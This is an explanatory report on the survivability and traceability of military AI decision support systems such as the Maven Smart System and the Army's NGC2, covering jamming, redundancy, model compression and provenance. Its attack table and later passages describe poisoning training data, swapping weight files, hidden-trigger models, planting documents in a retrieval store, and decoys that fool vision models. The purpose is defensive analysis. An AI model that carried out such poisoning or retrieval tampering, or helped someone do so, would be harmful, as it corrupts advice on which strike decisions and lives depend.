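# Survivability and Traceability of AI Decision Support Systems in Contested Environments

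## Decision support systems with AI and the conditions they face in war

An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and interpret information and to offer assessments or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, plan ammunition supply and compare courses of action. Much of this work takes place in contested environments, where an opponent tries to cut, falsify or destroy the links, data, computers and sensors that the software depends on. Survivability and traceability matter especially there. Survivability is the ability to keep giving correct and timely advice during an attack and to recover afterward. Traceability is the ability to follow a recommendation back to the people, model versions and data that produced it.

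Computer support for commanders is older than the present wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when specialists wrote out large decision trees by hand. In 1991 the US military introduced the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped planners move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. Many older tools apply a fixed rule. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an engineer can read the formula.

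Newer systems get their behaviour from training. Developers run a program on many examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "tank" or "no tank", and after each error an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers until the answers mostly match the labels. These numbers are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, stored in an ordinary file, and no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person could read. Training makes models far more capable with images and language than hand-written rules were, but also much harder to inspect.

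### Six functions

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), acknowledges that the literature offers no single clean definition of an AI-DSS. It instead defines the systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. One of its case studies illustrates these functions with a system for keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition. Nobody has yet built the whole system, though parts of it may be in development.

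Such a system would collect stock reports from the firing units, planned targets, road conditions and truck locations in one continuously updated knowledge base. It would use this knowledge base to generate information for a particular user, such as a list of the units likely to run short and the options for resupplying them. Planners could build a display for the task at hand without a programmer. The system would also automate the paperwork that follows a decision, for instance by keeping a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review. It would share the knowledge base with other authorised users, filtering the content by each user's security clearance and bandwidth. It would exchange data directly with other military systems, so staff would not have to retype figures from one screen to another, which is slow and error-prone.

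According to CSET, the hard part is the data. Much of what the software needs is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides, and staff copy it by hand from one file to another. CSET treats this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, but the origin of information also gets lost this way, since a pasted figure rarely comes with a note of its source.

### The line between advice and autonomous weapons

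Automating and interfacing go somewhat beyond advice. The US Army's version of the Maven Smart System, for example, can pass target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. That approval separates the system from an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues, following the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), define autonomous weapon systems as systems that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary and excludes software that physically controls a weapon, such as missile guidance in the last part of flight.

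The boundary between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on how a force uses the software, and the same code may serve either use. The ICRC's position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that target-recognition software could form the basis of an autonomous weapon or support a person's decision about a target. Yet according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover AI-DSS.

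Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this is a mistake, because the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person makes it. An analyst who picks from a ranked list of ten targets will probably not ask about the eleventh. The objection has merit, but decision support systems still differ from autonomous weapons because a person who can refuse a recommendation is a safeguard. How well this safeguard works depends on whether the person has the time and information to find out what the recommendation is based on.

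### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent American AI-DSS is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone footage. The system now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Users work on a digital map where yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike areas. They can approve or reject a target, change its priority, and send it to a unit with weapons. Language models were added later, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that they included Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic withdrew from the programme in 2026.

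Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. CSET's report gives a figure of 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Officials credit the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which took place between those two dates. NATO bought a version in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland has since signed its own contract.

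Supporters most often quote a figure from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Other equipment and procedures also changed in those 19 years, so the software does not account for the whole difference. But a staff of 20 cannot go back to a method that needed 2,000, and even a much smaller reduction in staff would change what happens when the system fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time from decisions could leave forces less resilient to a failure of the AI-DSS.

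Maven is also replacing older software and some manual work. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, and Terrill reports that the Marine Corps now uses a Maven application instead of its manual process for situation reports. The main advantage of a single system is that everyone works from the same data, but it also gives an opponent one very valuable target.

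### From sensor to action

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps ran at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers checked the images themselves and confirmed the target, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher. CSET's report dates the corps's first experiment with Maven to August 2020 and adds that it "did not go especially well". It took two more years for the system to become central to the corps's targeting.

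The data's path generally begins with a sensor, which may be a camera, a radio receiver or a soldier who writes down what he sees. The observation needs a time and a position, and the position often comes from satellite navigation such as GPS. A radio, satellite or cable link carries the observation to a database, where software converts it into a common format and attaches it to an object on the map, such as a particular building. This matching step is easy to overlook, but if it goes wrong, a correct observation supports a conclusion about the wrong building.

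Models then analyze the collected data. A vision model labels an image and gives the label a score between 0 and 1. Ideally, nine in ten buildings that score 0.90 for "depot" would be depots. CSET's report cautions that such scores are often dubious, since a classifier can give a wrong label a high score.

A language model, which answers questions in ordinary prose, usually works with retrieval. Its weights do not contain the latest reports, so a search program finds passages related to the question in a document store and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages. Retrieval keeps answers current without retraining and lets the software list the documents behind an answer. It also means that anyone who can insert a document into the store may be able to change the answer without altering the model.

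The staff receives a recommendation, typically a ranked list or a short text with a score. A person accepts it, rejects it or asks for more, and an order then goes to the unit that carries it out.

Two tools from cryptography can protect the files and messages along this path. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 64 characters for a file of any length, and changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different hash. Anyone who kept the original hash in a safe place can compute the file's hash again and compare the two to see whether the file has changed. A digital signature also links the file to its sender. The sender keeps one key secret, shares a matching public key, and signs the hash with the secret key. Any recipient can then use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key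 signed exactly this content. Both tools can reveal alteration, but neither shows whether the content is true, so a mistaken report can still have a valid signature.

### What an opponent can attack

An adversary can attack any step on the path, and the staff who rely on the advice can see the damage from some attacks much more easily than from others.

| Step | What an opponent can do | What the staff would notice |
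|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Build decoys, hide equipment, broadcast false positioning signals so that a drone records the wrong coordinates | Often nothing |
| Link | Jam the radio, cut the cable, disable the satellite terminal | Missing or late data |
| Database | Delete or alter records, plant false reports | A deletion perhaps, a small alteration seldom |
| Model | Plant false material in the training data, replace the file of weights | Normal answers, except on the inputs the opponent chose |
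| Computer | Destroy the command post, cut its power, break into the server | An outage, or nothing if the intruder stays quiet |
| Person | Stage activity that fits what the staff expect, flood them with plausible alarms | Time pressure |
| Order to act | Jam or forge the message to the unit | No reply, or a unit acting on wrong coordinates |

The entries marked "nothing" are silent failures, in which the system gives a wrong answer without warning. They are harder to notice than a jammed link or a burning command post. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoned training data, falsified sensor readings and models with hidden triggers among the dangers to an AI-DSS. Their evidence for these failures comes from experiments with commercial models, and they claim only that the same failures could plausibly occur in military operations.

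Communications trouble is normal near the front. Armed forces describe these conditions as DDIL (denied, degraded, intermittent and limited). A denied link carries nothing, a degraded link works with errors and delays, an intermittent link comes and goes, and a limited link is reliable but carries very little. At 10 kilobits a second, a 20-megabyte image takes nearly four and a half hours to send, while a line of text with coordinates and a score takes less than a second.

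Poor links also do harm in less obvious ways. When commands cannot reach a shared file, each edits its own copy, and the copies stop matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the danger in planning air strikes: a planner working from yesterday's copy could attack a site that new information has since moved from the target list to the no-strike list. A limited link may also force a unit to send small, heavily compressed images, on which a model trained on sharp ones may perform badly. An opponent who degrades the link can thus make the model's advice worse without access to the model itself. According to CSET's report, tools to warn operators of such failures automatically mostly do not exist yet.

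One response is edge computing, which runs the software on computers near the user, such as in a vehicle, rather than in a distant data centre. Harper quotes a Pentagon official who counts secure computing power, including power "containerized at the edge", among the department's biggest challenges.

### The warehouse

In a fictional example of these dangers, a brigade's AI-DSS gives a warehouse a score of 0.90 as an ammunition depot. The score is based on four inputs: a drone image of trucks at the loading dock, an intercepted radio message that mentions a delivery, a human report that calls the building a depot, and a database record that lists it as one. The operator sees four sources in agreement, but she does not know that the author of the human report never went near the warehouse and copied the statement from the database record.

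Suppose the system combines its inputs in the simplest reasonable way. Of the warehouses in the area, 10 per cent are depots, so before any evidence the odds are 1 to 9. Each input triples the odds, on the assumption that all four are independent:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90.

The copied report adds no information beyond the record. Without the report, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score is 0.75. If the record is years out of date, both inputs drop out, and the remaining two give even odds and a score of 0.50. A real system may compute its score inside a trained model, where nobody can see the multiplication, but it can still count the same fact twice.

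No opponent has done anything so far. Hashes and signatures would not have revealed the copy, because every file is intact and the author did sign his report. Only the report's provenance, the recorded origin and processing history of its content, would reveal it.

An opponent may jam the brigade's link shortly before the commander has to decide. If the jamming is complete, no advice arrives, and a staff that has given up its older methods has little to fall back on. If it is partial, the software may send only what fits: the coordinates, the word "depot" and the number 0.90. This meets a narrow measure of survivability because the advice arrives on time. But the image, the text of the report and the list of sources are not sent, and without them the staff cannot discover that two of the four inputs are the same. Investigators would later lack the same information, as they might after a strike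 such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

Under the opposite design, a brigade accepts no recommendation without a full record of its sources. On a bad link, it will often receive nothing until it is too late to act. Engineers who work only on survivability or only on traceability can easily make the other worse, because a recommendation and its evidence have to share the same few kilobits.

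## What survivability means for a system that gives advice

Engineers first defined survivability for aircraft and ships. Bryant (2021), in *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, traces the discipline to US aircraft losses in the Vietnam War and describes it as the capability to avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment. Avoiding and withstanding have separate measures. Susceptibility is the chance that a weapon hits the aircraft, and vulnerability is the chance that a hit disables it. Together they give the chance of surviving one engagement:

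P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(disabled given hit)

Suppose a missile battery hits 40 per cent of the aircraft it fires at, and half of those hits bring the aircraft down. An aircraft's chance of surviving one engagement is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Designers can raise this to 0.9 by halving either the chance of being hit or the chance that a hit brings the aircraft down. Submarines rely mostly on staying hidden, while tanks rely on armour. An aircraft that faces the same battery three times has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, of surviving all three engagements.

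Naval engineers add recoverability, the ability to restore function after damage, for example by putting out fires and pumping out water. If the crew restores function in time after one in four disabling hits, the ship's chance of survival rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

What counts as a loss depends on the system's purpose. Bryant distinguishes an attrition kill, in which the aircraft is permanently lost, from a mission kill, in which it returns safely but has not done its job. Jamming an AI-DSS typically causes a mission kill. The computers are undamaged and work normally an hour later, but by then the commander has had to decide without them.

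### Survivability under cyber attack

In the late 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the idea to computer networks, defining survivability as a system's ability to fulfil its mission on time despite attacks, failures or accidents. Because the definition concerns the mission, a network may lose half its machines and still survive. The definition also does not distinguish an attack from a broken cable. *Relationships Between Cyber Resiliency Constructs and Cyber Survivability Attributes* (Bodeau, Graubart and Laderman, 2019) gives a good reason for this, which is that adversaries exploit and imitate ordinary faults, so a defender may not know which one he faces.

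The aircraft formula still applies, but the numbers change. A missile battery has a limited supply of missiles, whereas an intruder can try again with almost no effort or expense. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defence that stops a trick once will usually stop it again. Even so, Bodeau and colleagues explain that cyber resiliency engineers assume an advanced adversary can get in and stay undetected. Setting P(hit) to 1 lowers the probability of survival in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.5, and any improvement has to come from limiting and repairing the damage.

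The US military has turned these ideas into contract requirements. Bodeau and colleagues list three pillars. Prevention means protecting critical functions from cyber threats, mitigation means detecting and responding to attacks so that the force can complete its mission, and recovery means preparing the system for the next fight. *Cyber Resiliency Framework and Cyber Survivability Attributes*, by Laderman, Bodeau and colleagues, quotes a Pentagon guide that also requires systems to adapt to adverse cyber events.

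*DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a US Joint Staff briefing, divides the four pillars into ten attributes. Six cover prevention: controlling access, making the system harder to detect, securing its transmissions, protecting stored information, separating critical functions, and reducing the number of ways an attacker can get in. The two for mitigation require the system to monitor itself against a known baseline and keep its essential functions running during an attack. The last two cover recovering the system and continually updating its configuration as threats change. As of 2023, the requirements were mandatory only for joint programmes, and the individual services could adopt them voluntarily.

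The briefing includes sample wording with blanks for the buyer to fill in. One example requires that, after an attack, the system can be restored to "a known good configuration from a trusted source" within a stated number of hours, with at least part of its capability. This is harder for an AI-DSS than for a flight computer. A model's weights change only when somebody updates them, so a hash can identify a good copy, but the document store may change every minute, and its last trusted copy may be several days old. Restoring that copy removes the false reports that an intruder planted, but also every true report that arrived after the copy was made.

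Pitcher also writes that cyber is digital and does not degrade "on a continuous analog scale", but this fits AI less well. A flight computer may either run or not run, but a vision model's accuracy can fall from 95 to 80 per cent as its images get blurrier, while every program on the computer still runs normally.

Adaptation is especially important for trained models, because an opponent can change what the models have to recognise. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how Russian forces in Ukraine adopted new camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the object recognition on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers worked with volunteer technicians to retrain the model on fresh images, and within days a software patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions. West and colleagues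 also warn that improvised changes like this may skip quality checks and leave units with different versions of the software. Those differences would also make it harder for a later investigation to establish which version gave a particular piece of advice.

### Related properties

Survivability overlaps with reliability, availability, robustness, resilience and security, but a system can have any of these and still fail under attack.

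Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which do not normally include an opponent. A headquarters server that has not crashed in two years is very reliable, but if it depends on a single satellite link, one jammer can cut it off. Six old laptops that crash every week could be more survivable if each holds a copy of the data and they rarely crash together.

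Availability is the share of time in which a system is ready to answer. West and colleagues recount an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The computer vision did not recognise the Marines as human because its training data contained nobody who moved like that. West and colleagues do not report any outage, so an availability statistic would not have shown this failure.

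West and colleagues define robustness as the ability to function despite disturbances or unexpected stresses. A vision model that labels trucks correctly in fog, at dusk and in heavily compressed video is robust. But if it runs on only one computer in one vehicle, a single shell can end the service, and the model's robustness to fog won't help restore it.

Resilience, in the same article, means recovery after disruption, damage or failure. Recovery alone may not be enough. If a server restarts ten minutes after every attack, but an intruder uses the same flaw to bring it down again five minutes later, staff can use it only a third of the time. An older Pentagon definition, which Bodeau and colleagues quote, applies resilience to the whole collection of systems that supports a mission. By that definition, a brigade that loses its AI-DSS and completes the operation with paper maps is resilient,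 even though the software did not survive.

Security protects information from people who have no right to read, change or block it. A system that checks every login with a distant server may lock out its own users when the link goes down, leaving staff without advice even though nobody has broken in. Conversely, an intruder who only reads the database breaches security without changing any recommendations.

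According to Pitcher, whether a system that meets 90 per cent of security standards is more survivable than one that meets 70 per cent depends on the risks that each has accepted in its critical functions. The Joint Staff introduced its survivability requirements after annual test reports repeatedly listed the same "dirty dozen" vulnerabilities in weapon systems that had signed approvals to operate.

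### Correct, absent and wrong advice

The survival formula has two outcomes, which are easy to tell apart for an aircraft. Advice has three possible outcomes. It counts as correct if it is accurate and arrives before the decision, absent if it arrives too late to use or not at all, and wrong if it arrives in time but is false. Wrong advice without a warning is a silent failure. A clear warning reduces the harm because the staff can then treat the false advice as absent.

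The definition includes the deadline because a correct answer that arrives after the decision cannot improve it. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that senses and acts on the physical world under strict time limits, describing its correctness as "inseparable from timeliness".

To add the third outcome to the formula, suppose again that 40 per cent of attacks reach an AI-DSS and half of those do harm. Of the attacks that reach it, 30 per cent cause an outage and 20 per cent make the advice wrong without any visible sign. The overall chances are then 0.80 for an unharmed system, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for an outage and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for a silent failure. After an attack, the staff see a working screen in 88 cases out of 100, and in 8 of those 88, or 1 in 11, the advice is wrong.

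Counting only outages can lead a buyer to the worse system. The following comparison uses two invented systems, tested under the same attack.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers in time | 99% | 85% |
| Share of those answers that are right | 80% | 95% |
| Correct advice | 0.99 × 0.80 = 79.2% | 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75% |
| Wrong advice | 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% | 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% |
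| Absent advice | 1% | 15% |

System B gives slightly more correct advice than system A and far less wrong advice. Over 1,000 questions, B gives about 43 wrong answers, compared with 198 from A. System A still scores 14 percentage points higher if the only measure is how often a system answers.

Which system is better depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Let *a* be the loss from an absent answer and *w* the loss from a wrong one. The expected loss per question is 0.01*a* + 0.198*w* for A and 0.15*a* + 0.0425*w* for B. A is better only if 0.14*a* is greater than 0.1555*w*, so an absent answer must be at least 11 per cent more harmful than a wrong one. This could be true of a rocket alarm whose errors are nearly all false alarms. A false alarm sends soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes, while a missing one may leave them in the open. For a recommendation to strike a building,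 a wrong answer is usually worse, because it may lead the staff to bomb the wrong people, whereas without advice they have to check the building themselves or wait.

The percentages in the table are also harder to measure in war than in an exercise. In an exercise, the organisers know where the real depots are and can mark every answer right or wrong. In war, a staff may learn that an answer was wrong weeks later or never, so it will have good records of outages and poor records of errors. An average error rate also may not show whether an opponent is causing particular errors. If B's errors are random, few of them will concern the most important targets. An opponent who can choose the errors may need only one, about the warehouse he wants to protect or the school he wants the other side to hit.

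A survivability requirement for an AI-DSS therefore has to specify the attack, the deadline, the minimum share of correct advice, the maximum share of wrong advice and the time allowed for recovery. A buyer might require the system, during two hours of jamming, to answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly within ten minutes and no more than 5 per cent wrongly, and to restore full service within six hours. If the figures in the table came from such a test, system B would meet both percentages. System A would meet the first but give almost four times as many wrong answers as the second allows.

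### Redundancy and shared faults

The usual way to improve survivability is redundancy, or keeping more than one copy of whatever might fail. Suppose a brigade runs its AI-DSS on three computers, or nodes, in different vehicles, and each node has a 0.8 chance of surviving an attack. If the nodes fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the chance that at least one survives is 0.992.

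Independence is a strong assumption, because the three nodes probably run the same operating system and the same model. Pitcher notes that one cyber "bullet" can disable many systems if they have similar connections or configurations, and he concludes that buying more systems no longer guarantees resilience. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one shared fault disables all three nodes, the chance that at least one keeps working falls to 0.95 × 0.992, or about 0.942. The risk of losing all three rises about sevenfold, from 0.8 to 5.8 per cent.

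Adding more identical nodes hardly helps. A fourth raises the result from 0.942 to 0.948, and no number of them can raise it above 0.95. Halving the chance of the shared fault would raise it to 0.967 with only three nodes. Money would usually be better spent on a second operating system or a separate update process than on another identical computer.

These figures cover only nodes that stop working. When a node gives wrong answers, one correct node among three is not enough, because the staff would need to know which one to believe. A majority vote can help. Suppose the question is whether a building is a depot, and each node is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of the three are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, which is better than 0.8 but well below 0.992. If all three run the same model on the same data, they make the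 same mistakes, so the vote is always unanimous and is right only 80 per cent of the time. An opponent who poisons the model can create a shared fault of this kind, and three matching answers could then make the staff more confident in a false result.

Running different models on different nodes would make errors more independent, but the models would cost more to maintain and test. Answers would also be harder to trace, since investigators need to know which node and which model produced them. Bodeau and colleagues describe a similar conflict between defensive techniques. Moving functions around a network or deceiving an intruder can help a system withstand an attack, but can also make it harder for defenders to monitor what is happening.

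### A system with week-old data

Some systems are hard to classify even with three outcomes. Suppose a brigade loses its link to higher headquarters, and its AI-DSS keeps working from a local copy of the data. A week later, the language model still answers every question fluently.

Whether the system's answers are correct depends on how quickly the facts change. If an artillery battery has a one-in-five chance of moving on any day, the chance that it is still in its last reported position after seven days is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. For a depot with a 1 per cent daily chance of moving, the figure is 0.93. The system therefore survives as a source of advice about depots but not about artillery. The staff may not notice the failure, because the model can describe both locations in equally confident language.

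An answer that includes the date of the observation can stay true after the situation changes. "The battery is at the crossroads" is probably false after a week, but "a patrol saw the battery at the crossroads seven days ago" is still true and may be useful. The system could also refuse to state the position of anything mobile once its last sighting is more than a set number of hours old, which would replace many wrong answers with no answer. It can do either only if it has stored when each observation was made. This piece of provenance improves both survivability and traceability, and it adds only a few bytes to the traffic on a poor link.

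### A system that shuts itself down

Another system stops giving advice whenever it is unsure, which can be sensible if it withholds individual answers. Suppose the developers of system A make it withhold its 14 least certain answers in every 100 questions, of which 10 would have been wrong and 4 right. Correct advice falls from 79.2 to 75.2 per cent of questions, wrong advice falls from 19.8 to 9.8 per cent, and absent advice rises from 1 to 15 per cent.

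The rule works only if the system's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors. It may work well for fog or blurred images, which tend to lower a model's confidence score. But a good decoy may raise the score, so the system would give the false answer and withhold some true ones. An opponent could also make the system uncertain, which is likely to be easier than making it give a specific wrong answer, because it may take only enough noise to push the score below the threshold.

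This attack achieves much more if the whole system shuts down. Pitcher's sample requirements call for "orderly, structured and prioritized" responses and let the commander disconnect noncritical subsystems. Daniels and Starling (2021), in *NATO Command and Control Resilience in Contested Environments*, recommend technology that degrades gracefully, meaning it retains some function after an attack disrupts critical processes. Sofia and colleagues add that software can do this by monitoring itself while it runs. For example, an AI-DSS might stop ranking targets but still display dated reports on the map.

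A complete shutdown protects the staff from wrong advice, but it is still a mission kill. Whether the force can accept that depends on how well it can plan without the system. A brigade with trained planners and a manual procedure could continue more slowly. A brigade whose staff had been cut because of the software probably could not, and its commander would be under pressure to switch the system back on before anyone knew why it had stopped.

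## Keeping the system running when communications and computers fail

An opponent can cut users off from an AI-DSS without damaging any computers by jamming the link that carries its data. A jammer transmits radio noise on the receiver's frequency. The receiver picks up this noise along with the signal, and how much data gets through depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise.

### How jamming slows a link

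In free space, a radio wave spreads out as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver is therefore:

J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) / (sender power × sender gain) × (sender distance / jammer distance)²

Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its power toward the receiver. The formula assumes that nothing blocks either path and that the receiver's antenna picks up both transmitters equally well.

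Suppose a brigade headquarters receives data from a transmitter 10 km away, while a jammer with the same power and gain operates 20 km away. The jamming-to-signal ratio is (10/20)² = 1/4, so the signal is four times as strong as the jamming. If the jammer moves to 5 km away, the ratio becomes (10/5)² = 4, and the jamming is four times as strong as the signal.

A formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948 gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors:

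C = B × log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

B is the width of the channel in hertz, and N is the natural noise. If the channel is 1 MHz wide and N is small enough to ignore, the link can carry log₂(1 + 4), or about 2.3 megabits a second, with the jammer at 20 km, and log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.3 megabits a second, with the jammer at 5 km. A 20-megabyte drone image takes a little over a minute at the higher rate and more than eight minutes at the lower one. Real radios carry less than Shannon's limit, and many lose the connection at a ratio that would still allow some data through in theory.

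Both formulas also show how the brigade can counter the jamming. If the receiving antenna is ten times as sensitive to power from the sender's direction as from the jammer's, the signal rises from a quarter of the jamming power to two and a half times it, and the capacity rises from 0.3 to 1.8 megabits a second. A radio that hops unpredictably between frequencies across a 10 MHz range achieves the same improvement if the jammer has to spread its power over the whole range. Hills can block the jammer, but they can also block the sender. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, mentions antennas on tethered drones that let radio signals pass over such obstacles.

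Destroying one jammer restores only part of a link's capacity if others remain. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes US Army engineers who disrupted communications during an exercise and warned that soldiers must expect many jammers in many places. Suppose the brigade faces one jammer at 5 km and three more at 10 km. Together they are 4 + 3 = 7 times as strong as the signal, and the link can carry about 0.19 megabits a second. After artillery destroys the nearest jammer, the other three still limit the link to about 0.42 megabits a second.

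### Jamming that looks like a fault

The Army's 4th Infantry Division held the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado in spring 2026 to test Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). NGC2 is a network of radios, computers, shared data and AI tools that the Army is developing to replace its older command systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*, the opposing side had about a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams. Domestic rules prohibited real GPS jamming, so the planners imitated it with other devices.

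The opposing force did best when it jammed only partially. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed switched on their sensing equipment and looked for a way around it. Soldiers with a slow, unreliable network assumed that something was broken and spent their time trying to repair it. A link that drops from 2.3 to 0.3 megabits a second, as in the earlier example, looks much like the result of a badly aimed satellite dish. The opposing force also varied the jamming at random to keep the units from coordinating.

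Officials told Breaking Defense that NGC2 will get algorithms to distinguish jamming from ordinary faults, but these are still planned and the exercise did not test them. A simpler remedy is to switch links whenever delivery falls below a set level, whatever the cause.

The Army calls its ranked list of links a PACE plan, for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The links usually get slower toward the end of the list, so a unit also has to decide in advance what it will send on each. The speeds below are invented but plausible.

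| Link | Speed | 20-megabyte image | 5-kilobyte list of sources | 100-byte location and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: satellite internet | 10 Mbit/s | 16 seconds | Instant | Instant |
| Alternate: vehicle radio network | 1 Mbit/s | 2 min 40 s | Instant | Instant |
| Contingency: long-range radio | 10 kbit/s | 4.4 hours | 4 seconds | Instant |
| Emergency: shortwave text | 300 bit/s | About 6 days | A little over 2 minutes | 3 seconds |

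The image becomes impractical to send at the third step, but the list of sources gets through on all four links. So when a brigade receives only the word "depot" and a score of 0.90, the sources are usually missing because of how someone designed the message. Five kilobytes holds about a page and a half of plain text, which is enough to identify each report, its date, and any other report it was copied from.

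The communication links on the list also need to be independent, so that one failure does not disable them all. A satellite terminal and a mobile phone network use different frequencies, but both stop working if they share a generator and it fails. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO keep secondary systems for passing information and rehearse their use, instead of making a digital copy of every existing procedure. Soldiers who have never used the emergency link will probably not get it working during an attack.

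### Running the model near the user

Edge computing makes the staff less dependent on the link. NGC2 has four layers: applications, a common data store, the infrastructure that runs them, and the transport that moves data between users. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a design in which some vehicles act as hubs, with computers that can run applications locally when the link to the division fails. Tanks and other vehicles connect to a hub as "spokes". A spoke can therefore work without the division's cloud, the remote servers that normally store its data, if it has a working connection to its hub or enough software of its own.

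The Army's budget request shows how much of the difficulty is physical. GAO counts roughly $3.3 billion for NGC2 in the 2026 request, of which about 89 per cent is for transport and infrastructure and only 4 per cent is for the data layer. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) quotes an Army project manager who says that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story" from the strategic level, where storage and computing power barely constrain AI.

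Memory is one of the main constraints. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 35 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card with some room left for the text it is processing. Engineers call this kind of compression quantisation. Four bits can represent 16 values, so if a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, the software can round each weight to the nearest 0.1, and 0.34 becomes 0.3. The file also has to store the step size for each group, which makes it slightly larger.

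Compression also makes the model faster. A typical language model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each piece the computer must read all the weights. If the memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second, the 16-bit model can produce at most 1.4 pieces a second and the 4-bit version 5.7. A model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits, could produce 50. Its answers would usually be less informed and less well reasoned, but a staff that needs a short answer within a minute may prefer it.

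The accuracy lost to rounding depends on the task. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. There was practically no loss with one 8-bit format, a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with another, and similar results when only the weights were stored in 4 bits. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports an average loss of about 0.8 per cent for 8-bit models, but losses of up to 59 per cent for some 4-bit models on tasks with very long inputs. The losses tended to be worse in languages other than English.

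The harder conditions are closer to those of intelligence work. An AI-DSS with retrieval may give its model a long set of reports, some in the opponent's language. A developer who tests the small version only on short English questions could therefore miss most of the damage.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the full model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, and the compressed model answers 89. The compressed model may have missed just one more question, or it may have missed six that the full model got right and correctly answered five that the full model missed. In the second case, the brigade's vehicle and the division's server would give different answers to 11 questions despite their nearly identical scores. This is one reason an investigator who replays a question needs the version of the model that originally answered it.

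### Messages that wait for a link

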